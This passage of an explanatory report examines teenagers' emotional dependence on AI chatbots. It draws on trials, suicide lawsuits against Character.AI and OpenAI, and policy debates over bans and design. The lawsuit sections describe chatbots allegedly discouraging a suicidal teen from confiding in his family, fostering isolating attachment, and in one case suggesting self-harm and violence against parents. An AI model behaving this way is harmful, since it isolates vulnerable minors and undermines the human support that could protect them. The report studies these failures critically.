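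The narrow intervals are also evidence that a month of warm conversation doesn't seriously harm the average adult. But participants talked to the chatbot for only a few minutes a day, which left plenty of time for friends, so the trial can't show what happens to a teenager who spends whole evenings with one.

Participants who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they did no worse than a separate group who had talked to the AI only once, so the emotional conversations may have failed to help rather than caused harm.

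Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who wanted the AI more while liking it less, a pattern that resembles the early stages of addiction. They found it in 23% of participants. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed the pattern. When the conversations were also about emotional topics, about one more showed it for every 11 people.

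The 23% figure could easily alarm readers too much. The researchers classified people by how their ratings changed over four weeks, using sadness at the end of conversations as a proxy for wanting. Someone can fit the pattern without losing sleep or finding it hard to stop, so it is at most an early warning of emotional dependence. The pattern also appeared among people who talked to the colder models.

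### What happened when people went without AI

Taking the chatbot away tests more directly whether it displaces contact with people. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned about half to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the rest for one day, and used software to block more than thirty assistants. Like the year-long Character.AI study, this study was not designed around teenagers.

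Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, a small change that would move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The two-week group also saw people in person more often (by 0.18) and felt better supported (by 0.10), while their general mood did not clearly change. Two weeks after the trial ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16, although only 442 participants answered that survey.

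About 84% of these people used ChatGPT most often for productivity rather than as a friend, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the conversation topics the researchers collected. In written answers, some participants said that without AI they had asked relatives, friends or colleagues for help. Others said they had more free time or paid closer attention to the people they were with. About 42% of the answers described little or no change.

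Participants knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness, so some of the effect may come from their expecting a break to help. The trial also enrolled only people willing to stop using AI for two weeks in exchange for $40 a week, so the most dependent users are probably missing from the results.

If the effect holds for teenagers, homework help deserves as much attention as late-night personal conversations. A student who asks ChatGPT about a chemistry problem no longer has to message a classmate, and some of those messages would have led to conversations about other things. An assistant could suggest comparing answers with a friend before the test. This idea is an inference from the trial, which did not test it.

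### Whether chatbots cause loneliness or follow it

Suppose the 14-year-old from the group chat talks to a chatbot every evening and is lonelier by spring. According to the displacement account, the chatbot caused this by filling the hours in which she would have called someone. According to the compensation account, she was already lonely because her friends had dropped her, so she turned to the chatbot. The two effects could also reinforce each other. Her friends leave her out, she turns to the chatbot for comfort, the comfort makes it easier to put off repairing the friendships, and after another month without talking to her friends she needs the chatbot more.

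These accounts call for different designs. If chatbots displace people in a young user's life, an assistant should keep conversations short so that she has time for others. If she uses a chatbot to make up for a lack of company, shorter conversations would only take away a comfort, so the assistant should focus on helping her find someone to talk to. If the two effects reinforce each other, the assistant should do both, and start early.

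The three explanations also predict different results. If the chatbot is displacing her contact with people, pausing it should increase that contact. If she is only using it to compensate for loneliness, a pause will leave her as lonely as before, or lonelier, but a new friend should reduce her use of the chatbot. If displacement and compensation form a loop, the pause should increase contact and the new friend should reduce use.

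The trial by Zhao and colleagues supports displacement, at least for people who use AI mostly for practical tasks. The 18 Reddit posts that describe using the bots less after new friendships, relationships or other priorities are consistent with compensation, though teenagers who were already losing interest in the bots may have been more ready to make friends. Each half of the loop therefore has some support, but the evidence for the two halves comes from different people using different products.

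Researchers could test, in the same teenagers, whether chatbot use reduces contact with other people and whether a lack of contact increases chatbot use. They could survey a large group every week about chatbot use, time with friends and loneliness, and see which tended to change first within each person. A trial would be more convincing. Half the teenagers would pause their chatbot use for a month, and half of each group would join a group activity such as a drama club. The researchers would then measure how much the pause increased contact with others and how much the activity reduced chatbot use after the pause ended.

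Such a trial should report results separately for teenagers with and without a close friend, because an average could hide opposite effects in the two groups. Pausing chatbot use may lead a popular 16-year-old to spend more time with friends but leave an isolated one without support. One user in the larger Reddit study had relied on an app to manage their mental health and lost access because they were a minor. Researchers would therefore have to offer human support to anyone they asked to stop.

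For now, it seems most likely that loneliness and app use reinforce each other among the heaviest users of companion apps, since many Reddit accounts begin with loneliness and go on to describe neglected friends. For a teenager who mostly asks a general assistant about schoolwork, the evidence suggests that the assistant replaces at most a small amount of time with other people.

### How rare severe dependence appears to be

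In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to it. It looked for attachment that comes at the expense of a user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations, which is close to emotional dependence. At that rate, a school of 1,000 pupils who all used ChatGPT every week would have one or two such users.

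OpenAI's estimate is more than 150 times lower than the 23% in Kirk and colleagues' trial, mainly because the two measure different things. OpenAI looked for signs of trouble in what people typed, whereas Kirk and colleagues asked all participants how they felt and counted those whose wanting rose while their liking fell.

OpenAI's method will miss some dependent users. A teenager who roleplays for five hours a night may never tell the chatbot that she has stopped seeing her friends. The method can also count people who are not dependent, such as a boy who jokes that ChatGPT is the only one who understands him. OpenAI wrote the definition, built the tools that apply it and has a commercial interest in a low number. It warned, however, that such conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates might change.

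An estimate for one week in October would miss someone who became dependent in January and recovered by April. The share of people affected at some point in the year must therefore be at least as high as the weekly share, and is probably higher.

The estimate combines users of all ages, which is its largest gap for this age group. Teenagers could be more prone to attachment than adults, or less so if they use ChatGPT mainly for homework. The estimate also leaves out companion apps, which companies design for attachment and which come up often in the Reddit accounts. Even a low rate matters because a few cases have ended in a young person's death.

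OpenAI could produce a more useful estimate by surveying a random sample of users aged 13 to 17 over a school term. The survey would ask whether they had tried and failed to cut down their use, and whether their sleep, schoolwork or friendships had suffered. OpenAI would then count the teenagers who answered yes to both questions.

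## Learning from the deaths and lawsuits

Several families have sued chatbot companies after their teenage children died by suicide. Their lawsuits quote long passages from the teenagers' chats, including exchanges in which the chatbot could have directed a teenager in danger to someone who could help.

Most of a lawsuit is allegation, meaning one side's account. A company's admission about its own product is stronger evidence, and a court's finding is stronger still because a judge or jury has weighed evidence from both sides. Anyone in the United States who is thinking about suicide can call or text 988 at any hour, and people elsewhere can contact a local crisis line or the emergency services.

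### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, began using Character.AI in 2023 and spent months talking to a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. The conversations became romantic and sexual. His parents arranged for him to see a therapist, and he went to five sessions, but *The New York Times* reported that he preferred to discuss his problems with the character. He died by suicide in February 2024.

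When he told the character that he sometimes thought about suicide, it told him not to talk like that. It said it would not let him hurt himself or leave, and it would die if it lost him. The character discouraged suicide, but the only reason it gave him to stay alive was itself. The chatbot could have dropped the role and asked whether his mother or his therapist knew.

His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024. She alleged that Character.AI had designed an app that drew children into such relationships, and said it had never shown her son a crisis line. She also alleged that in another exchange the character dismissed one of his reasons for holding back.

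Character.AI said it was heartbroken, and it added a pop-up that directs users to a crisis line when they type certain phrases. It also said that Sewell had rewritten some of the character's replies to make them more explicit. In court, it argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. A federal judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed in May 2025. At that stage, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would support a claim.

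In 2026, Character.AI settled several lawsuits over self-harm and suicide, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. Garcia's was among them, so no jury will decide whether the chatbot contributed to her son's death.

### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. Over the following months he told it about his anxiety and then about thoughts of suicide. He died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August.

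They allege that ChatGPT repeatedly came between Adam and his family. When he wrote that he felt close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it replied that Adam had let his brother see only one version of himself, while ChatGPT had seen everything and was still his friend. After he described a conversation with his mother, ChatGPT told him it was wise, for now, not to open up to her about his pain.

Adam later wrote that he wanted to leave a sign in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. According to his parents, ChatGPT urged him not to, and suggested making their chat "the first place where someone actually sees you". This is the clearest missed chance in the three cases, because Adam had already thought of a way to let his family know. ChatGPT could have urged him to go to a parent at once, and suggested what to say first.

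OpenAI denied responsibility in the answer it filed in November 2025. It said that Adam's suicidal thoughts had begun years before he used ChatGPT, and that he had broken its terms of use and got around its safeguards. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. Both sides quoted from the same chats, and both descriptions could be accurate.

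In a post published on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI had already acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer. For example, ChatGPT might correctly mention a crisis line the first time a user expressed suicidal intent but give a harmful answer many messages later. OpenAI was describing ChatGPT in general and did not concede that this had happened to Adam.

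Other claims against OpenAI have followed. Eight state attorneys general sued it on 14 October 2026 in separate but coordinated cases, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Two days later Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal organisation that represents families, announced three more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

### Juliana Peralta and Character.AI

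Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, used Character.AI for about three months before she died by suicide in November 2023. Her parents sued in September 2025. Much of the evidence they quote comes from her conversations with a character called Hero.

Some of those conversations began with an ordinary problem. When Juliana complained that her friends didn't answer her messages, Hero agreed that this hurt, thanked her for always making time for it, and reminded her that it was there for her. The girl left out of the group chat might find the same reply kind. But it compares her friends unfavourably with the chatbot and doesn't help her find out why they went quiet.

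Hero took the same approach when Juliana said she was suicidal. It told her not to think that way and promised that they would work through it together. Her parents allege that the app did not direct her to help, warn them of the danger or stop the conversation. Character.AI said it took users' safety very seriously and had invested heavily in it. The family's case was settled in the same group as Garcia's, so it too ended without a finding.

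### How the conversations went wrong

ChatGPT allegedly approved of Adam keeping a secret from his mother. Teenagers sometimes have good reason not to tell a particular parent something, and an assistant that insists they tell that parent could put them in danger. But if Adam's mother was the wrong person to tell, ChatGPT should have helped him think of someone else, such as his brother, whom he had just mentioned.

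The chatbots also placed themselves above the people in the teenagers' lives. This can begin as sympathy. A teenager complains about his parents, and the chatbot, which has only his account, agrees with him a little more strongly each time. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) describes an extreme example from a Texas lawsuit. Two families, whose children were 11 and 17, alleged that a chatbot had told one of the children to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time.

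OpenAI's figure of more than 100 referrals is evidence of a different problem. Even if every one was well worded, by the tenth there was good reason to think the suggestion wasn't working, though a designer who only counted referrals would score these conversations as a success. ChatGPT could have asked what had happened when Adam tried to talk to someone. OpenAI notes in its own answer that Adam said he had reached out to people and they had ignored him. A teenager in that position needs help with a second attempt, perhaps with a different person or in plainer words.

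Long conversations make these problems worse. A model bases each reply on the conversation so far, and after several weeks of intimate messages, that conversation contains many examples of the model acting as a confidant and few of it suggesting other people. Its safety training may also have used mostly short conversations. Both explanations are plausible, but OpenAI's admission shows only that the safeguards can weaken, not why.

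Finally, software can detect danger without alerting anyone. The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, yet never ended a conversation or notified anyone. Character.AI also gave risk scores to users it flagged, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), but it may not have been doing so when Sewell or Juliana died. OpenAI introduced parental alerts after the Raines sued.

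### What a case can establish

One well-documented conversation can prove that a failure is possible. If the quoted messages are genuine, ChatGPT could discourage a suicidal 16-year-old from letting his family know, regardless of its rules. The chats also show the order in which things went wrong, which a survey cannot show. Juliana complained about her friends before any crisis, so an assistant needs to start pointing users toward people well before they mention suicide.

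Deaths and lawsuits cannot show how often chatbots harm young users, because families do not sue when a chatbot persuades a teenager to wake her father, and newspapers rarely hear of it. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* summarises a review by Chung and colleagues of 36 cases from media reports, in which adolescents accounted for a disproportionate share of the severe outcomes. Adolescents may be more vulnerable, or journalists may be more likely to report a child's death.

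Surveys can estimate how often chatbots encourage self-harm, but with less detail. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. Younger adolescents reported this more often than older ones. The figure is alarming, but it depends on what respondents remembered and how they understood the question. Some may have been thinking of a dark roleplay they had asked for, and others of a reply like the ones Adam received.

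A case also cannot prove that a chatbot caused a death. Millions of teenagers use chatbots, and some of them would have died by suicide even if chatbots did not exist. Suicide usually has several causes, and despair may lead a teenager to talk to a chatbot more. To know what the chatbot contributed, one would have to know what the same teenager would have done without it. A court can still hold a company liable if its conduct was a substantial factor in the death, even if it was not the only factor.

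The models in these cases are also old. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* reports that chatbots have become much better at responding when a simulated teenager states a suicidal intention outright, though they still gave harmful replies in other tests it covers. The patterns in the lawsuits are best treated as a list of things to test in a current model.

Outside researchers could learn more from complete chat histories than from the excerpts that lawyers choose. With the families' consent, they could find every point at which a teenager mentioned another person and record whether the chatbot's reply made contact with that person more or less likely. They would need to do the same for teenagers who came to no harm to tell which replies were unusual.

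### Character.AI stops open-ended chat for under-18s

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended conversations with its characters for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it would limit them to two hours of chat a day and lower the limit as the date approached. They could still make videos and stories with the characters, and the company would introduce a new system for checking ages.

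Its announcement cited news reports and questions from regulators but did not mention the lawsuits, as Futurism noted in *Scratch That*. The company also raised the broader concern that open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". If so, better filters would not be enough. Some users in the larger Reddit study by Namvarpour and colleagues disagreed and wanted limits on sexual content that left teenagers free to use the chatbots for comfort and creative writing.

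Many teenagers took the change badly. One wrote on Reddit, "I cried over it for days", according to Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots* (2025), which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report. A 13-year-old said she was losing her memories with the bots, and another teenager had used the app for comfort when friends or a therapist were unavailable. Character.AI apologised to its young users and gave them time to download their chats. It also worked with the outside services Koko and ThroughLine to help at-risk users find support.

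*Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of the app, describes enforcement of the ban as weak and says that young people reportedly still got in by giving a false age. A 15-year-old who does this loses the ban's protection, and the app treats her as an adult. She may also hesitate to tell a parent about a problem that began there. Garcia wanted proof that the company could verify ages, IBTimes UK reported in *Character.AI Bans Teen Chats with Chatbots* (2025).

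Less than a year later, on 12 October 2026, the company filed for bankruptcy and blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". The platform would close if no buyer would keep it running, according to *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company told the court its finances would have been unsustainable even without the legal costs. This suggests that the business had problems beyond the lawsuits and the loss of teenage users.

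The sale raised the question of who would own the chats. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to a plan to auction the platform with the histories of more than 21 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors. On 2 December the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a firm backed by the investment company Octave Advisors, as the winning bidder, with an offer of more than $32 million. Disney is to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims.

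The buyer will not receive the accounts or data of under-18s, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). But the company can exclude only the accounts it knows belong to minors, so the chats of teenagers who gave a false age may be sold with those of adults. Both deals still need approval from the bankruptcy court, which has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

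### Ending a dependence without leaving the user alone

Before the ban took effect, Jodi Halpern, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that teenagers might feel as if a best friend or boyfriend had died. She supported the ban but asked California's health department to tell parents to watch their children closely in the following weeks. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, which reported her warning, also described how Sewell became despondent when his mother took away his phone after he misbehaved at school. After his death, she came to see his despondency as a mixture of withdrawal and grief.

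Taking a phone away is an ordinary punishment, and nobody can say whether it contributed to his death. But a parent who doesn't know her child uses a chatbot can't know that she is taking that away too, or that her child may need her more that week. Many parents probably don't know, given how few users in the RAND survey had told a trusted adult.

Most research on losing a chatbot concerns adults. When Replika removed erotic roleplay in 2023, negative posts on Reddit rose and stayed higher for nearly a month, according to *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*. Users who felt their companion had become someone else reported more mourning and worse mental health. Some of the 58 Soulmate users studied in *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) experienced that companion app's closure as the loss of a relationship. Such distress may be an expected response to losing a source of support,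 as *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* argues, so a teenager who cries over losing a chatbot isn't necessarily ill.

Very different circumstances may explain why these findings seem to conflict with the trial in which adults who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely. Those adults had volunteered, knew when they would get ChatGPT back and mostly used it for practical tasks. Teenagers on Character.AI had no choice, and some were losing what they regarded as a friend.

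*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of online companion communities, found that people who chose to end the relationship with their chatbot showed more closure, while those who thought a change could be undone often got stuck trying to fix it. A teenager who can return by entering a different birth year may get stuck in the same way. The study also found that no platform had deliberately designed how these relationships should end.

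Character.AI's phase-out gave teenagers four weeks' notice and a list of places to find support. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media wanted a slower process, with more effort to connect distressed teenagers to clinicians and teach parents how to recognise dependence. But a slower process would leave teenagers longer with a product that the company itself considers unsuitable for them. If a chatbot is encouraging a child to harm himself, the conversations should stop that day, with an adult present.

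For a teenager in less danger, the order of events probably matters more than how many weeks the withdrawal takes. Gradually lowering her time limit frees an hour each evening but doesn't give her anyone to spend it with. Some of the teenagers on Reddit drifted away from their bots once they had made friends, so a company that plans to withdraw a chatbot could first help each heavy user choose someone to tell and write the message with her. She could then set the date of her last conversation, within a limit, and the person she chose would know when it was coming.

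## Deciding how far the assistant should discourage reliance on itself

Character.AI withdrew its chatbots from teenagers after some had come to depend on them. Designers of a new assistant can decide how much reliance to allow before anyone depends on it. Lawmakers, companies and advocates have proposed four main approaches: keep minors out of these conversations, pass them to a human quickly, support them while helping them find other support, or leave the choice to them and their families. They disagree partly because they have different teenagers in mind. A rule that would have protected Sewell Setzer could leave a boy who is afraid of his father with nobody to talk to.

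### Keeping minors off companion chatbots

The GUARD Act, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in October 2025, would ban companion chatbots for everyone under 18 and make companies verify users' ages. A Senate committee approved it unanimously in April 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill, AB 1064, that would also have banned companion chatbots for minors. Both bills appear in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that opposes such bans.

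Common Sense Media wants teenagers to avoid emotional conversations with general assistants too. For its *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, testers posed as teenagers with various mental health conditions and talked to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. The chatbots usually responded well to a single explicit statement about suicide, but in longer conversations they missed signs of illness or drifted onto side issues. They offered diet tips to testers who described symptoms of an eating disorder, and ChatGPT advised one tester on hiding scars from self-harm. Models released since then may do better.

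The best argument for a ban is that, unlike every other approach, it doesn't depend on the chatbot recognising who is in danger, which the chatbots failed to do in these tests. Young people may also be poor judges of the risk. *How AI Can Impact Adolescent Well-Being* (Gallagher, 2025) quotes a warning from the American Psychological Association that young people are likely to place heightened trust in AI characters, particularly those that present themselves as friends.

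A ban on emotional use is easier to apply to a companion app than to a general assistant. Character.AI can close its chats to minors, at least to those who give their real age. But a girl may be asking ChatGPT about chemistry when she mentions that she has been crying all day, and a ban would require ChatGPT to refuse to discuss the crying. She might conclude that she shouldn't have mentioned it, and be slower to tell anyone else.

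### Handing over to people quickly

Many teenagers already have these conversations, so Common Sense Media also advises companies on how to handle them. It wants "rapid handoff to appropriate human care", by which it means firm advice to see someone as well as a direct connection to a counsellor. If companies cannot build adequate ways to escalate and follow up, it wants them to disable mental health support for teenagers.

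Common Sense Media is mainly concerned that a teenager who believes a chatbot is helping may wait longer to tell a parent or doctor, and that her symptoms may worsen while she waits. An early handover is also simpler for the chatbot, which only has to recognise that something may be wrong, while a clinician works out what. The concern about delay is reasonable, but the organisation tested chatbots and did not follow teenagers, so it did not measure whether using chatbots delayed their seeking help.

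Pointing a user to other people quickly matters most when she describes hearing voices, barely eating or hurting herself. After a falling-out among friends, doing so quickly could do harm. The girl with the group chat doesn't need a clinician, and her sister is asleep. If the assistant ends the conversation after two replies, she has neither comfort nor a plan for the morning.

Anthropic raises a similar objection to automatic referrals. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic rewrites Claude's rulebook to explain why values matter*, the company cites "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics" as a training rule that can backfire. A model that learns to follow it rigidly might come to put following procedure ahead of helping people in general.

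### Supporting the user while building up other support

OpenAI wants ChatGPT to keep helping teenagers while it encourages them to turn to people. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) bases the U18 Principles on four commitments:

- Put teenagers' safety ahead of any goal that conflicts with it.
- Encourage teenagers to build relationships offline and to use sources of help they can trust.
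- Respond to teenagers in a way that suits their age, neither talking down to them nor assuming they are adults.
- Be open with them about what they can expect from ChatGPT.

These commitments leave a lot to judgement. OpenAI ranks safety above its other goals, but the list doesn't settle how often ChatGPT should bring up offline relationships with a 17-year-old who finds the suggestion condescending. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026) restates the commitments and adds that ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence. It also sets new limits on romantic language and claims to have feelings. OpenAI has also begun publishing tests of how its models treat under-18s. The listed areas include self-harm, eating disorders and violence, but not dependence or whether ChatGPT encourages users to talk to people.

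Anthropic relies more on explaining to Claude why it wants it to behave in certain ways, and keeps strict rules for a few high-stakes matters. It does this in a new constitution for Claude, which it published in January 2026 and uses in training. Anthropic hopes Claude will "treat users like intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them". When a user mentions suicide or self-harm, Anthropic wants Claude to respond with compassion and point them to a helpline, a professional, or trusted friends or family.

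Anthropic requires users of its own app, Claude.ai, to be at least 18 because it considers younger people more vulnerable to harm from chatbots. If a user gives an age under 18 in a conversation, software flags the account for review, and Anthropic closes accounts it confirms belong to minors. A 16-year-old who mentions her age while describing a bad night could therefore lose the conversation, which gives her a reason to lie about it. Common Sense Media notes that Claude's age limit relies on self-reported ages, though relatively few teenagers say they use Claude directly.

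Teenagers can also reach Claude through other companies' products, such as a tutoring app. Anthropic asks organisations that serve minors to add safeguards such as age checks, content filters and monitoring, and requires them to tell users that they are talking to an AI. It may also provide a child-safety system prompt, though it warns that such measures can fail. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic asks it to treat users like intelligent adults, which is poor guidance for talking with a 13-year-old, so these additions matter.

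Continued support gives the assistant time to learn whom the user might tell and to help her prepare. But if the girl feels better after an hour with ChatGPT, she has less reason to wake early and find her sister. In Kirk and colleagues' trial with adults, a warmer manner increased attachment without improving emotional health. This approach depends on the assistant's suggestions leading users to talk to someone they trust, and nobody has yet shown how often that happens.

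### Preserving access and choice

ITIF argues that a ban would cut young people off from support at hours when friends and relatives are unavailable, or when the adults around them cannot handle a conversation about mental health. Many young people also use chatbots to talk privately about sexuality, gender, illness or relationships. ITIF objects to requiring companies to collect logs of children's chats, partly because some parents don't have their children's interests at heart. It supports parental controls and crisis referrals, and does not want an unregulated market.

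In its *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025), the American Psychological Association acknowledges that some young people may have no other private or psychologically safe outlet, especially if they have few trusted adults or live in unsafe homes. For them, "talk to your parents" may be dangerous advice, and a ban would remove their only outlet.

Christ (2026), who mentors young people through a text-based app, including some in unsupportive or unsafe homes, has drawn a different conclusion. In *How AI Disrupts the Teen Mental Health Field*, he calls on lawmakers to ban chatbots' most human-like features. In his experience, teenagers who use AI companions heavily often send him blunt commands as if he were a chatbot, though he admits that social awkwardness is common at that age. His work also weakens the case for open access, because it shows that a teenager who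 can't talk to her parents may still be able to text a trained person.

### What parents and psychologists recommend

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, asked eight parents and 13 experts in developmental psychology to comment on excerpts from Character.AI conversations donated by 11 users aged 13 to 21. Both groups saw some value in emotional support from a chatbot, especially for a teenager who has no confidant or struggles to put feelings into words. One interviewee said that friends and parents tend to offer too many opinions when a young person only wants someone on their side. For self-harm or lasting illness, interviewees saw the chatbot's role only as leading the user to other people, which one expert called "a little kick out the door before therapy".

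Twelve interviewees would accept some romantic or intimate roleplay if it suited the user's age and maturity, while six thought it unacceptable for anyone under 18. Yu and colleagues conclude that blanket bans and keyword filters cannot keep young users safe. But they interviewed a small group recruited online, counted anyone with a relevant degree as an expert, and did not interview any young people.

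They found that parents tended to judge risk from a single worrying message, while experts looked for repetition. Dependence is a pattern, so designers should also look for repetition. One long conversation after a bad day is no reason to discourage reliance, but the same conversation every night for a month may be.

The American Psychological Association advises people not to use chatbots in place of a qualified clinician, though it accepts that some people may use them alongside therapy. To prevent dependence, it wants clinicians to encourage patients to treat chatbots as practice for human contact, not a replacement for it. For example, a patient with social anxiety might rehearse introductions with a chatbot, but she must then introduce herself to people. The APA also asks developers to add break reminders, make chatbots less human-like, and ensure that they never persuade users to avoid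 real-life conversations.

It also recommends limiting a chatbot's memory so that users don't feel they are in a continuous relationship. But a limited memory makes it harder for the chatbot to detect the repetition that experts look for. A company could solve this by having the app count how often a user seeks comfort late at night, without letting the chatbot recall what she said.

The APA lists three signs of over-reliance: preferring the chatbot to people, hiding its use, and spending excessive time with it. Secrecy is the hardest to interpret. Most of the chatbot users in the RAND survey had told nobody about it, and many of them may have thought it not worth mentioning. A gay teenager with hostile parents may hide his chats so that they don't find out he is gay.

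Psychologists report both benefits and harm among patients who use chatbots. The APA surveyed 1,242 psychologists in April 2026, according to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians. Among those with patients who used chatbots, 68% said that these patients felt supported or validated, and 36% reported patients becoming dependent. Only 6.3% of the psychologists invited took part, and the figures are not specific to teenagers. The percentages are also shares of psychologists, so they don't show how many patients become dependent.

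### What a 12-year-old and a 17-year-old can decide

The APA's June 2025 advisory on adolescents says age is "not a foolproof marker for maturity or psychological competence", as the UNC School of Education (2025) reports. Age is still informative for designers, because ITIF puts the full development of deductive reasoning and the ability to understand long-term consequences at around 15 or 16. A 12-year-old may understand that ChatGPT is a computer program but not foresee how talking to it every night could affect her friendships months later. A 17-year-old can usually follow an explanation of that risk, and within a year she will be deciding as an adult how much to rely on the assistant.

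A child's capacity to make a decision also depends on the decision. In the 1985 Gillick case, Britain's highest court held that a child under 16 could consent to medical treatment if she understood well enough what it involved. The same child might be able to consent to a vaccination but not to major surgery. By the same reasoning, a 12-year-old can decide which friend to confide in, even if she isn't ready to decide whether an AI should be her main confidant.

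The assistant should involve other people sooner with a 12-year-old, and accept less reliance before doing so. With a 17-year-old, it should explain why it is suggesting someone and accept a refusal unless she is in danger. Mood also matters, because a 17-year-old who reasons well on a Saturday afternoon may not at one in the morning after a break-up.

Companies' published rules reflect little of this difference. The U18 Principles cover everyone from 13 to 17, although Arthur Evans, the APA's chief executive, encouraged developers to be more protective of younger users in a statement that OpenAI published with them. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* lists "user autonomy" among the things ChatGPT should balance for adults. For teenagers, it adds protection from harmful topics and encouragement to seek real-world support. A 17-year-old also needs some of the autonomy listed for adults.

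### Why some disclosures depend on privacy

Doctors keep most of what a teenager tells them confidential because she might otherwise stay silent about sex, drugs or self-harm. They make exceptions when she or someone else is in serious danger. Yu and colleagues make the same case for chatbots, arguing that teenagers disclose more when adults are not constantly watching them. One of their experts doubted that any young person would willingly use a platform that logged every conversation for parents.

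A 15-year-old who thinks he may be gay, and has heard his father mock gay people, takes a risk if he tells a relative, because he can't take it back or control who hears it next. With a chatbot, he can find out how it feels to say it and wait before telling anyone else. If the assistant urges him to tell his parents, he may close the app, or he may follow the advice and be hurt by how his father reacts. The assistant could instead ask whether anyone he knows has spoken kindly about gay people, and leave the timing to him.

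A chat that a young user's parents can't see is still not private in the way a doctor's appointment is. The company keeps a record, which the APA warns could be exposed in a breach or used to build a commercial profile of the user. Former Character.AI users have also seen a bankrupt company put chat histories up for sale. An assistant should never promise a young user secrecy, especially if the company may alert a parent in an emergency.

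### Whether the user would endorse the reliance

A designer can respect a young user's judgement without treating everything she does late at night as a considered choice. One test is whether she would still endorse her reliance on the assistant when she is rested and understands what she has gained and lost from it. A student who checks her chemistry answers with ChatGPT would probably be glad of the help. The teenagers who asked strangers on Reddit how to quit Character.AI had already decided they didn't want to rely on it.

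A user's preference in the moment is weaker evidence. ITIF defends agreeable chatbots by citing a study in *Science* in which people preferred flattering models even when the models gave bad advice. But people can enjoy flattery and later regret acting on it, so the finding supports concern about flattery at least as much as it supports allowing it.

The test is harder to apply to the users who matter most. A lonely boy may sincerely endorse talking to a chatbot every night because he has nobody else to talk to. He is probably right, given his options, but he might choose differently if he had a friend. A 12-year-old may not be able to imagine the alternatives, so adults have to guess what she would think, and they tend to assume she would agree with them.

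The assistant can at least ask users how much they want to rely on it, preferably in the daytime. If a user says she wants to stop chatting by eleven at night and talk to her friends more, it can remind her at eleven. The reminder may annoy her, but she set the goal herself.

### Whether steering users toward people is paternalistic

Discouraging a teenager from relying on an assistant can be paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with her choices for her own good. She might object that she asked for help with a quarrel, and that whom she confides in is none of a software company's business. The objection has force, because some relatives make things worse, even though adults often assume that any contact with people is better than contact with a machine. The company also has a selfish motive for referring her to others, because it can cite its referrals in court, as OpenAI did in the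 Raine case.

The usual reply is that the product already steers the girl toward itself. Common Sense Media points out that chatbots end their replies with questions, return to sensitive topics from earlier chats, and agree with users in ways that keep them talking. If the assistant never mentions her sister, the girl's choice between the two isn't free, because only the chatbot keeps inviting her to continue. Even ITIF, which opposes most restrictions, criticises companions that become "sad" when a user doesn't log in, though it wants parents to control such features.

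That is a good reason to stop drawing users toward the chatbot, but it doesn't by itself justify steering them toward people. There is a reasonable case for doing so with minors, because adults owe children more guidance than they owe one another, and a user can easily ignore a suggestion. The steering becomes objectionable if the assistant hides the purpose of its suggestions, withholds ordinary help until the user agrees to tell someone, or repeats a suggestion after the user has explained why it won't work.

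OpenAI says it intends to optimise ChatGPT's replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Anthropic says it wants to avoid AI systems that exploit people's emotions to increase engagement or revenue. Both are statements of intent, and OpenAI's leaves the company to decide which time on its site is beneficial.

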